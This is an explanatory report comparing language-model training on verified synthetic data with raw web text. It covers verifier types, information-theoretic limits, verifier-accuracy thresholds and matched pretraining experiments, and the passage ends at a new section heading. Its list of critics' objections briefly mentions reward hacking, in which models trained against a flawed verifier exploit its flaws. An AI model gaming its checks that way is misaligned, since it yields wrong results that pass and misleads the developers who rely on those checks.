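# Training AI on Verified Synthetic Data Compared with Raw Internet Text

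## What are raw web text and verified synthetic data?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a huge amount of writing, which developers have mostly taken from the public web, where nobody had checked it for errors. Developers now also train models on text that models generate, and for some of that text, they keep only what an outside check, such as a proof checker or a test suite, accepts. Supporters expect this checked text to make models more capable, more truthful and safer. People often conflate the question of whether text from models helps at all with the question of whether checking it for correctness adds anything.

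### How a model learns from text

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, called the loss, equal to −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the loss. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), assigning every token the same probability would have given a loss of about 10.8, and the best model trained on unfiltered web pages reached 3.37.

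The formula has no term for whether the text is true. Suppose someone posts this word problem on a forum: "Allan brings 5 balloons to a park and Jake brings 6. Jake buys 3 more at the park. How many balloons did Jake bring?" The answer is 6, but the top reply gives 9 because its writer added the balloons that Jake bought. A model that trains on this page lowers its loss by raising the probability of "9".

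Training runs in three stages. Pretraining is the longest and gives the model most of its knowledge and its command of language. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the largest of six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Mid-training continues the same prediction task on a smaller, more carefully chosen selection, 1.9 trillion tokens for that model, with more mathematics, code and examples of following instructions. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out that the term has no standard definition. Post-training shapes the model's behaviour, partly through imitation of good examples and partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. When an automatic check of each answer supplies the score, developers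 call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

### What a web crawl contains

Most web text for training comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The version that Mohri and colleagues used, which stops before 2023, holds 240 trillion tokens. Much of the archive is hardly prose. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) lists navigation text, advertisements, templates and duplicated material. From here on, raw web text means text from a crawl with little or no selection. Filtered web text is what remains after rules or a classifier have selected for quality.

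*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI filtered web text for its open model of the same name. The team started with 252.6 billion documents and removed 84.6% of them using rules about web addresses, length, symbols, repetition, spam phrases and language. Two thirds of the remainder were exact copies of other documents, and further rounds of deduplication left 9.7 billion. The team then scored each page with a classifier trained to tell explanatory answers and chat transcripts from ordinary web pages, so a high score means roughly that the page resembles a helpful reply. Other recipes are stricter, including one tested by Mohri and colleagues that keeps 2.1% of the crawl.

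None of these steps tests whether a page is true. The classifier stage in *CuraWeb* (2026), which cut a corpus from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion, scores writing, coherence, completeness and safety. The balloon thread could do well on all four. Even gibberish sometimes gets through. Some site owners run tools that feed crawlers endless machine-made nonsense, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found a page of it in FineWeb, a filtered corpus that developers can download. The page includes the phrase "largely outside of the population of Las Vegas". FineWeb's language filter had correctly scored the page as English, with a confidence of 0.985. Such pages rarely get through, since the filters that the study reproduced kept only 3.0% of the archived nonsense pages.

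On textbook facts, though, web pages are right much more often than wrong. Mohri and colleagues matched crawl pages to exam questions in four subjects and had a model label what each page implied about the answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. In every subject, supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by more than ten to one. When a fact appears on many pages, the correct pages can outweigh the errors, but a word problem that appears on only one forum page has no other copies to offset a mistake.

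### The kinds of synthetic data

Synthetic data is training text that a model or a program writes. It now makes up a large share of some models' training data. *K2-Horizon* describes a pretraining corpus of 22 trillion tokens and reports that its models trained on about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. More than half of Olmo 3's mid-training mix is synthetic.

To make rephrased text, a model rewrites an existing document. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) used a small open model to rewrite crawl pages in clean, well-structured English in the style of Wikipedia, about 550 tokens at a time. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) used the method to build a dataset of 486 billion tokens. A model that rewrites the balloon thread will fix the spelling and lay out the question and solution neatly: Jake brought 6 balloons and then got 3 more, so the answer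 is 9. The model may happen to correct the mistake, but the procedure doesn't require it to, and the error may look more authoritative than it did on the forum.

Textbook-style text starts from a topic or an outline. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, the generator wrote each chapter from the outline alone, often with exercises and answers, and a whole book was about 5,000 tokens long. Textbook-style generation can overlap with rephrasing. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rephrasing*, grouped related documents, planned a table of contents and generated a book from them. Models mid-trained on these books scored 1.17 points higher on average than models mid-trained on separate rewrites of documents from the same pool.

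The third main kind is solutions to set problems. The K2-Horizon team collected about 250 million mathematics problems and had two open models write out reasoning and an answer for each, producing about 1.2 trillion tokens. The team also used ordinary programs to write text. They added questions to web pages, such as how often the letter "g" occurs, and the answers are exact because a script computed them.

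One corpus often mixes all of these, and its labels can be misleading. For example, about 40% of the "filtered web" portion of the training corpus for *Limite 1B* (2026), a small mathematical model, consists of synthetic rewrites.

Synthetic data is not always verified. The K2-Horizon team, for example, did not compare its mathematical solutions with reference answers or run its generated code. It argues that a model learns from each token separately, so a solution that contains "2+2=5" teaches one wrong token among thousands of sound ones, while strict checking would discard the whole solution and make the data less varied. This is a serious argument about long solutions, but it is weaker for short factual text, where the wrong token may be the only one that matters. Unchecked synthetic text can also be less accurate than the text it imitates. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025),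 a model that judged documents for factual errors found more in the synthetic documents than in real ones.

Verified synthetic data is synthetic data that developers keep, or reward, only if a verifier accepts it. A verifier is anything outside the generator that accepts or rejects its output. For the balloon problem, a model might write eight solutions, and a short program would compare the last number in each with the stored answer, 6. The developers would discard solutions that end in a different number, such as 9, and use the rest as training text. If they train the model on the accepted solutions, have it write new ones and repeat the process, they are using a generate-check-retrain loop.

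### How much a verifier guarantees

Verifiers differ greatly in how much their approval guarantees. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, ranks them by the source of the standard they check against and by what a pass guarantees. The standard must be independent of the model as well as outside it. A second model's answer is outside the first, but both may go wrong in the same way. Yin also separates correctness from completeness. Substituting a number into an equation can prove that it is a solution, but not whether there are others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) ranks verifiers differently, calling human review the gold standard and automatic tests merely deterministic, meaning that they give the same verdict every time. The verifiers below are ordered by the strength of their guarantee, so human judgement comes last even though it can be applied most widely.

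| Verifier | What a pass certifies | How an error about the balloons could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The translated statement is 6 + 3 = 9, which is true |
| Unit tests | The code gives the expected output on the tested inputs | The code adds purchases, and Jake buys nothing in every test |
| Reference answer | The final answer equals the stored one | The solution doubles the 3 purchased balloons and gets 6 |
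| Source document | The document supports the text | The rewrite gives 9, and so does the forum page |
| Human or model judge | The judge approved | The judge overlooks the word "bring" as well |

**Formal proof checkers.** Lean is a programming language in which people and models write mathematical statements and proofs. A small core program called the kernel checks every step. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes that the kernel checks proofs but not statements. Somebody has to translate the original problem into Lean, and the translation can drop a condition or run into a quirk of the language. For example, Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 when working with whole numbers from zero upwards. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 Lean problems, many of them variants of one another, and got 4,833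 warnings. The software certified the defect in 398 cases, for instance by producing a counterexample.

Machine translation into Lean is least reliable when the reasoning is faulty. Experts who reviewed *LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' proof steps into Lean, found it unfaithful on 18 of 1,038 correct steps and on 22 of 117 incorrect ones. Often the student's mistake kept the Lean version from compiling, and the system corrected the mistake without flagging the change. A filter that did the same would approve the corrected proof and let the original mistake into the training data.

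**Unit tests** run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with expected ones. They can pass a wrong program (a false acceptance) or fail a right one (a false rejection). *SWE-ABS* (2026) traces false acceptances to code that the tests never exercise and to tests that accept superficially right behaviour. How often passing code is wrong varies with the task. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), 4 of 216 repairs (1.85%) that passed the tests but differed from the reference were wrong, and the same paper cites 6.5% for a sample of programs written from scratch. Those tests came from programming contests, and tests written by models are much poorer. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) required a test suite to reproduce the reported bug, accept correct repairs and reject incorrect ones, and the best system did all three on 9.21% of tasks.

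**Reference answers** are easy to use and fairly reliable. In 1,000 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, *KisMATH* (2025) found 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that wrong answers from GSM8K had carried over into a later dataset built on it. Correct answers can also be rejected because of formatting. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a grader that marks "4.00" wrong because it accepts only "4". *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found the balloon problem in SVAMP, a published set of arithmetic problems, with 9 as the official answer. A program using that key would reject every correct solution and keep the forum's mistake.

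Even a perfect answer key can verify only a solution's final answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution that sets up a completely wrong equation, solves it to get −827, and in the next step gives the correct answer, 73. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that models often reach correct answers to olympiad problems through flawed reasoning. These solutions pass a final-answer check, so the model trains on their flawed steps as well as their correct answers. *PRIME* (2026) therefore argues for checking the derivation too, which usually requires a judge.

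A verifier, usually a model, can check text about the world by comparing each statement with a **source document**. This check shows only that the text agrees with the document, so the text is only as true as the document. Yin argues that no fact-check of open-ended subjects can be complete, because there is no full list of what a text should cover.

**Judges** can assess anything, including style and tact, but they offer the weakest guarantees. A model judge can be very consistent. *Rubricon* (2026) reports that when one model repeated its verdicts eight times, they agreed on 97.2% of criteria. But consistency doesn't establish accuracy, because a judge that made the same errors every time would reach 100%. Human experts' errors are less likely to match the generator's, though experts are too expensive to check trillions of tokens.

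### The claim and its critics

Proponents of verified synthetic data make three claims. The first is that models become more capable because they learn more from it than from web text. The second is that these models are more reliable and safer, in that they state fewer falsehoods and behave more as their developers intend. The third is that improvement compounds, because each better model writes better data for the next round.

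According to TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), Szegedy, chief scientist of Morph Labs, sees translating mathematics into machine-checkable form as both a path to AI safety and a source of data for models that surpass human scientists in specialised fields. Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm and an interested party, makes a bolder claim on its page for an interview with the founders of Harmonic, which builds mathematical AI on Lean. The page, *Why Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic Think AI Is About to Change Math*, suggests that self-improvement in mathematical AI could continue indefinitely. Transformer's *Synthetic data is more useful than you think* argues more modestly that people find it much easier to check an example than to write one. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang,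 Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that simple correctness criteria can matter as much as the size of a dataset. A 2024 forecast went further than any of these, predicting that models would come to learn largely, perhaps entirely, from curated synthetic data, which would also give developers closer control over the models' values.

Critics raise several objections:

- A model that writes its own lessons cannot add knowledge that it lacks, unless the verifier or some other source supplies it.
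- With enough computing power, Mohri and colleagues found, models do better on the whole unfiltered crawl than on any selection from it that they tested.
- Strict checking discards useful and varied text, as the K2-Horizon team holds.
- Human writing may contain something that generated text does not reproduce, a possibility that the researcher Yunzhen Feng raised with Transformer.
- Repeated training on unchecked model output can bring on model collapse, a loss of quality or variety.
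- Models that train against a flawed verifier learn to exploit its flaws, which researchers call reward hacking.
- Much of what people want from a model, such as sound judgement or honesty about doubt, has no verifier stronger than a judge.

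## Where does the new information come from when a model writes its own training data?

Suppose a model has learned from the forum page to answer the balloon problem with 9. Its developers have it generate a million more solutions and train it on all of them. Most of the solutions end in 9 and a few end in 6, but nothing marks the 6s as correct, so the model doesn't learn the right answer. Critics of synthetic data can cite a theorem, the data processing inequality, in support of this intuition. Supporters reply that a verifier adds outside information, that computation can make latent knowledge usable, and that judging an answer is often easier than producing one.

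### The data processing inequality

The theorem is about mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures in bits how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to training. Let X be the truth about a task, D the training data and Z the trained model. If training has no access to X except through D, then

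I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D).

In words, the model holds no more information about the truth than its data did. The proof is short. The information that D and Z together carry about X splits up in two ways:

I(X; D, Z) = I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z).

The bar means "given", so I(X; Z | D) is the information the model adds about X when the data is already known. By assumption that is zero, which leaves I(X; Z) = I(X; D) − I(X; D | Z). Mutual information is never negative, so I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; D).

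Now suppose a model Z₁ writes text and its successor Z₂ trains on that text alone. The same argument gives I(X; Z₂) ≤ I(X; Z₁), so Z₂ has at most as much information about X as Z₁ had. In practice it usually has less, because a finite sample of text leaves out some of the information in Z₁. Random sampling makes the text more varied, but it adds no information about balloons because the random numbers are unrelated to them.

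Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, argue that a similar limit follows from the training goal. If a model is trained to reproduce its predecessor's output, perfect training makes it a copy. Otherwise the new model differs from its predecessor and may be better or worse, but the loop includes no standard for judging which.

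### What a verifier adds

The inequality holds only while nothing from outside enters the loop. Li and colleagues write S for an outside signal, such as a verifier's verdicts, and the limit becomes

I(X; Z₂) ≤ I(X; Z₁) + I(X; S | Z₁).

The last term is the information about the truth that the verdicts add to what the model already had. When a program filters the balloon solutions against the stored answer, the new information, including any mistakes, comes from whoever wrote the answer key. *Why Synthetic Data Works*, a 2023 blog post, had already given this explanation under the name "side information".

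A verifier's pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information. If a fifth of the model's attempts are right, a verdict carries at most about 0.72 bits on average, and less if the model could have predicted it. These figures are upper limits, since the model may not learn all of that information during training. The model must also produce a right answer sometimes for the verifier to be useful, because if every attempt is wrong, the verifier rejects them all and leaves nothing to train on.

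The signal has to stay independent of the model, too. Li and colleagues describe a judge model that had to infer unstated criteria from a conversation and then check replies against them. They repeatedly retrained it on its own verdicts while keeping the replies the same. Its acceptance rate fell each time, until it rejected nearly everything. The work is unfinished and they give no figures, but it shows how a verifier can drift from what it is supposed to measure.

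A verifier's verdicts are only one way for new information to enter the training data. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) sort successful uses of synthetic data by four ingredients: well-designed prompts, knowledge from a stronger model, deliberate choice of which examples to include, and external verifiers. Many of the studies they list combine several of these. So when a model improves after training on verified synthetic text, verification may account for only part of the improvement, or none of it.

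### What computation adds

Classical information theory treats anything that could in principle be computed from the data as already present in it. By that definition, someone who knows the product of two huge prime numbers also knows the primes, although finding them might take longer than a lifetime. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses the example of an intercepted, encrypted message that contains an enemy's plans. The plans are of no use until someone decrypts the message, and in that sense computation can "create usable information".

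AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, with no human games to learn from. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the rules and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe, while the trained network stores megabytes of information. Classical measures of information assume an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out perfect play from the rules, so by those measures AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

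They propose a measure for learners with limited computing power, which they call epiplexity. Consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T. Choose the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average number of further bits needed to write down the data with the program's help. Epiplexity is the length of P*, the part of the data that a learner can absorb as structure. The second term, evaluated at P*, is the part that looks random to a learner with that time limit. A string of alternating 0s and 1s has little of either. Pure noise has a lot of randomness and almost no structure. For a neural network, a rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between the curve of its training loss and the level where that curve ends up.

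Finzi and colleagues tested the idea with cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. Language models had to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. The models learned the pattern almost at once with rule 15 and made no progress with rule 30. With rule 54 they kept improving as computing power grew, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three programs are almost identical and take the same amount of computation, but only rule 54 produced much worth learning. The researchers' proof that a deterministic program can create information for a limited learner covers only apparent randomness, as in the output of a random number generator. The evidence that such a program can also create useful structure comes from experiments like this one.

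Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't make data useful for a given task. It doesn't make data true, either. A corpus of word problems that always added Jake's purchases to what he brought, even when that was wrong, would still contain a rule that a model could learn perfectly.

The link between epiplexity and performance had little testing until Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained small models on five kinds of text, such as Wikipedia and scientific papers. Estimated epiplexity correlated with average accuracy on seven tests (r = 0.88), but there were only five data points and the result was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05). A model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 43.3% when its training data was chosen by epiplexity, compared with 42.8% for the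 best existing selection method and 42.2% for no selection. With a model a tenth that size, the lead over the existing method was 0.1 percentage points.

Su and colleagues also trained a generator to write text from which a second model would learn as much structure as possible. Although no verifier checked the text, the second model did better on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, than a model trained on an untuned generator's output. Tuning the generator can evidently make synthetic text more useful even without correctness checks.

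Computation helps most where the answer follows from what the model already has, as in mathematics, programming and games. It can't recover a football score that nobody wrote down. Zenil and colleagues, though sceptical, accept this distinction. They hold that the total information sets an upper limit, and that search methods differ in how much of that information they make accessible.

### Judging without being able to produce

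A person who can't solve a sudoku can still check a completed grid. If models share this advantage, they could filter their own output. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f),

where J is average accuracy, f is the model that writes answers and g is the model that judges them. When f and g are the same model, no outside information enters. Any gain has to come from the extra computation spent on judging, which brings out something the model already had.

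The gap depends heavily on the task. Song and colleagues gave 288 four-by-four sudoku puzzles to four sizes of Qwen-2, a family of open models. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts added 17 percentage points. For the three smaller models, filtering changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. They apparently lacked the careful reasoning needed to check a sudoku, even though checking one is easy in theory. A model that never learned a fact also has little basis for judging an answer about it, and on trivia questions even the largest model gained less than one point.

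*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) did find a gap for facts, though it usually closed with enough training. Davidson and colleagues taught eight open models invented facts, such as that "Hoibalbali" cures a made-up disease, and tested the models throughout training. The models could recognise a fact before they could recall it. This is compatible with the trivia result because Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers themselves, whereas the models in the trivia test had to catch their own mistakes, which are the ones they find most plausible. When Davidson and colleagues then changed a fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as well. Such a model would let outdated text through if used as the verifier.

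A model's skill at judging answers can develop separately from its skill at producing them during training. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a verifier built from a model's own probabilities can be accurate even if the model almost never produces a correct answer. The paper's test case is the Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, which is hard to find but easy to check. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training a model to produce answers did not improve its judgement of them, but training it to judge answers did improve the answers it produced.

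A model's judgement of its own answers tends to be unreliable on problems just beyond its ability, where it would be most useful. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used logic puzzles in which the solver must work out who is lying. A 4-billion-parameter model taught itself to do better on puzzles with two or three characters, but without an answer key it could not progress to puzzles with six to eight. A 1-billion-parameter model often changed right solutions into wrong ones when trying to correct them.

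### Right answers that the model cannot pick out

Feng and colleagues measured how much correct material a model's output contains and how little of it the model can identify on its own. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 200,000 examples to predict the eigenvalues of a five-by-five grid of numbers. These are five values that summarise how the grid stretches space. Ordinary software can compute them, so the team could check any prediction. They counted a prediction as correct if its total error was below 1% of the total size of the true values.

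The transformer was right 20.2% of the time with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next token at each step. The team then used beam search, which builds several candidate answers in parallel. They scored the most accurate candidate and, separately, the one the model gave the highest probability.

| Candidates per problem | Best candidate is right | Model's preferred candidate is right |
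|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 34.9% | 19.7% |
| 10 | 43.1% | 19.5% |
| 25 | 53.2% | 19.3% |
| 50 | 60.4% | 19.2% |

With 50 candidates, the set contained a right answer three times as often as the model picked one by its own preference. The experiment tests only one kind of self-judgement, though. The team did not ask the transformer to check its work, and it could not have done so because it outputs only eigenvalues.

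New models outperformed the original transformer when an outside check selected their training data. The team trained each new model from scratch on a million examples and counted predictions within 2% as correct, a looser standard on which the original transformer scored 66.9%. A model trained on unselected output scored 60.5%. Keeping only predictions that passed the check raised this to 72.1%, and using the best of 50 candidates raised it to 84.0%. Feng and colleagues' conference poster reports a larger run in which the transformer made 12 million predictions and about a fifth passed the 1% check. A model trained on those reached 95%.

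These are large gains, but the verifier needed the true eigenvalues of every grid, and the team could have trained on those instead. The experiment shows how selection works, but not that it saves anything. Data that passes a check also doesn't help every model. One that already scored 93% fell to 87.3% after further training on the best-of-50 set.

### How accurate the verifier has to be

Real verifiers make mistakes, and Feng and colleagues worked out how many a learner can tolerate. Let *p* be the generator's error rate, φ the share of right items that the verifier keeps, and ψ the share of wrong items that it keeps. Out of everything the generator writes, the right items that survive make up (1 − *p*)φ and the wrong items that survive make up *p*ψ. The share of errors in the training set is therefore

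*p*ψ / (*p*ψ + (1 − *p*)φ).

This is below one half when *p*ψ < (1 − *p*)φ. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(φ + ψ) < φ, and dividing by φ + ψ gives

*p* < *p*\* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

The threshold *p*\* is thus the generator error rate at which half of the kept items are wrong. With no verifier, φ = ψ = 1 and *p*\* is 0.5. With a perfect verifier, ψ = 0 and *p*\* is 1, so any generator that is sometimes right has an error rate below the threshold.

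If a generator is wrong 60% of the time, and a verifier keeps 90% of the right items and 10% of the wrong ones, then 36 right items and 6 wrong ones remain from every 100, so 14% of the training set is wrong. With this verifier, most of the training set is right as long as the generator's error rate is below a threshold of 90%. If the verifier instead keeps half of the wrong items, the threshold drops to 64%. A generator that is wrong 70% of the time is then over the threshold, because the verifier keeps 27 right items and 35 wrong ones from every 100, which makes 56% of the training set wrong.

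Feng and colleagues prove that a model's accuracy drops at this threshold from 100% to 0%, because above it the model learns the opposite of the truth. The proof covers simple classifiers, not language models. It assumes unlimited data, two possible labels for every item, and a verifier that judges each item independently and is equally accurate on both labels. Under these conditions, errors can't cancel out because each item has only one wrong label, and with unlimited data the model always learns whichever answer is in the majority, right or wrong.

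The effect is more gradual in practice. In simulations with limited data, a weak verifier gave its best results at around 10,000 selected examples, and adding more made the model worse. The team also tested the eigenvalue task with verifiers that kept every right prediction and a set fraction of the wrong ones. Without checking, even 10 million examples, 50 times the original training set, produced a model worse than the generator, while perfect checking nearly doubled accuracy. The new model overtook the generator at a *p*\* of about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that lets through roughly 54% of wrong predictions. Feng and colleagues describe 0.65 as close to the generator's error rate, as the theorem would suggest, but the 20.2% accuracy they report for greedy decoding implies an error rate of nearly 80%. Training seems to have worked despite more errors than the theorem allows,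 which is plausible for numerical answers because wrong predictions scatter in different directions and many are near misses. Errors from a shared misreading, such as adding Jake's purchases, would do more harm.

### When the stronger model selects worse

The last experiment used ordinary language. Feng and colleagues took the 307,000 English training examples from XLSUM, a collection of news articles with professionally written summaries. They trained Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 12.5% of these examples and had it summarise all the training articles. They then kept 12.5%, 25% or 50% of its summaries, selected in one of four ways, and trained a fresh Llama 2 on the selection. They scored the resulting summaries with ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a summary shares with the professional one.

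- **Comparison with the professional summaries** worked best. The top 12.5% of generated summaries produced a better model than training on all 307,000 professional ones.
- **Llama 2's own preference**, meaning the summaries to which it gave the highest probability, also produced a model that beat the generator.
- **Llama 3's preference** did about as well as random selection, although this newer model wrote better summaries than Llama 2.
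- **Random selection** did worse than the generator when the amount of data was the same, and nearly caught up with more.

The scores ran from roughly 0.29 to 0.34 on a scale that goes up to 1, so the differences are modest. The best method needed a professional summary for every article, so it saved no human work. ROUGE-1 doesn't measure accuracy, so a summary with one wrong name could score very well.

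Llama 3's poor results as a verifier follow from the formula. The threshold depends on φ and ψ, which describe how a verifier rates this generator's output, and a model's skill at writing summaries doesn't determine either number. Feng and colleagues estimated *p*\* for each method, and the ranking matched that of the results. They suggest that Llama 2 selected summaries that were easy to learn from, while Llama 3's selections depended less on the quality of Llama 2's writing.

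Song and colleagues found the opposite tendency in mathematics, where larger models were better at filtering a given generator's answers. But they asked models to grade each answer as right or wrong, whereas Feng and colleagues used only the probability that a model gave to the text, which reflects how familiar the wording is as well as how good the summary is. A stronger model may well be the better verifier when asked to check.

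Feng and colleagues attribute Llama 2's success with its own summaries to new information in the articles. The generator had trained on an eighth of the articles, but the selection drew on the whole collection, so the new model saw news stories that the generator had not. The result therefore does not violate the data processing inequality. In the eigenvalue task, the model could only choose among its own answers to a given problem, and choosing by its own preferences did not improve its performance.

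## Does synthetic text beat web text in pretraining?

Interest in synthetic pretraining grew out of Microsoft's Phi models. According to *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the AI company PleIAs and several universities, Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model from 2023, trained mostly on synthetic textbooks and matched the scores of much larger models. Cosmopedia, an open dataset from 2024, took the same approach. It contains more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories, all generated by the open model Mixtral, according to Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*. Later Phi models brought back selected web text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* says the Phi-4 report credited synthetic text with better reasoning but acknowledged that it could leave a model less grounded in facts and more likely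 to make things up.

Finished models such as Phi-1.5 differ in design and length of training as well as in training text, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of the text. Later studies trained matched models on different data to isolate that effect. None of them compared checked with unchecked synthetic text, so their results can't show what verification adds.

### Mixtures beat either ingredient

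The largest set of matched runs comes from Meta, where Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They used Mistral, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to turn unfiltered Common Crawl pages into three kinds of text: rewrites in the style of Wikipedia, rewrites as questions and answers, and textbooks with short chapters. They cleaned up the output with simple rules but did not check it for correctness. They then trained models on the crawl alone, on each kind of synthetic text alone, and on mixtures that were one third or two thirds synthetic. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, and models with up to 3 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens.

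Models trained only on rewritten web text, of either kind, did not reduce their loss on unseen human-written text faster than models trained on the crawl, and models trained only on synthetic textbooks did clearly worse. With larger amounts of training data, however, models trained on one third rewrites and two thirds crawl reached the same loss as models trained on the crawl alone 5 to 10 times faster.

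A speed-up of that size can come from a small difference in loss. Kang and colleagues described the loss of each mixture with the formula

L(D) = B/D^β + E,

where D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and B and β set how quickly the loss approaches it. Suppose that β is 0.3 and that the crawl has brought the loss to within 0.20 of E. With a fifth of the data, the loss would have been about 0.32 above E. A mixture that does 0.12 better at that earlier point is five times as fast, even if 0.12 is only a few per cent of the total loss.

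The best proportion of synthetic text depended on its type. In a finer search, Wikipedia-style rewrites worked best at about 30% at every scale. For questions and answers, the best share fell from about 50% in small runs towards 30% in larger ones. Small runs did best with less than 5% textbooks. In the 1-billion-parameter runs, a mixture with one third textbooks overtook the crawl after about 20 billion tokens, while one with two thirds stayed behind.

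Kang and colleagues examined word frequencies to try to explain why mixtures did better. Every source lacked some words that were common in the test text, which favours mixing sources. But mixtures beat even the crawl, which had the word frequencies closest to the test text of any source, so similarity to the test text can't be the whole reason.

### How good the competing text is

Few developers train on an unfiltered crawl, so synthetic text that beats one may still be no better than the text they would otherwise use. BeyondWeb, a method developed by Maini and colleagues at DatologyAI, rewrites selected web pages in many formats, for example as questions and answers or in the tone of a teacher. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in the outcome. The paper describes no check on whether the rewrites are correct. The team compared BeyondWeb with RedPajama, a lightly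 curated web corpus, and with three mixtures of 60% RedPajama and 40% synthetic text. The table gives average accuracy on 14 benchmarks.

| Training text | 1B parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 3B parameters, 180 billion tokens | 8B parameters, 180 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama alone | 50.7% | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| With question-and-answer rewrites | 52.5% | 55.3% | 58.4% |
| With Cosmopedia | 52.2% | 55.8% | 58.6% |
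| With synthetic text from Nemotron-CC, an Nvidia corpus | 54.3% | 58.8% | 61.1% |
| BeyondWeb | 57.4% | 60.8% | 63.7% |

The largest BeyondWeb model needed 23.2 billion tokens to match what the RedPajama model achieved with 180 billion. But some of that advantage may come from the source pages, because BeyondWeb started from a high-quality selection of a different corpus.

A smaller experiment by Maini and colleagues separates the effect of rewriting text from the effect of its source. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each, and half of every training set was the same high-quality web text. The model averaged 45.6% when the other half was ordinary web text, 48.6% when it was rewritten ordinary text, and 49.2% when it was rewritten high-quality text. Rewriting therefore added 3.0 points, and the better source added another 0.6. In a related test, training on 20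 billion tokens of real text without repeats gave only 46.2%, so at this small scale rewriting helped more than fresh web pages did.

Books are a harder baseline to beat than web pages. Tao and colleagues replaced the human-written books in a 200-billion-token mid-training mix with synthetic textbooks, which their pipeline planned and wrote from groups of related documents. A model checked the outlines, but nothing checked the facts in the finished text. Average accuracy on 28 benchmarks rose from 54.8% with human-written books to 55.9% with synthetic ones. Separate rewrites of the source documents gave 54.7%, no better than human-written books. Training on the synthetic textbooks cut into separate sections lowered accuracy to 54.9%. The wording was identical, errors included, so the gain depended on keeping related sections together.

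This result is compatible with Meta's finding that textbooks performed poorly. Meta's generator worked from an outline and wrote chapters that averaged about 450 tokens, and textbooks made up at least a third of the text in the main comparisons. Tao and colleagues gave their generator source passages for every section, produced books with a median length of 44,200 tokens, and used them for 8% of the mix. Either the better books or their smaller share of the mix could explain the difference.

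### When the training text resembles the test

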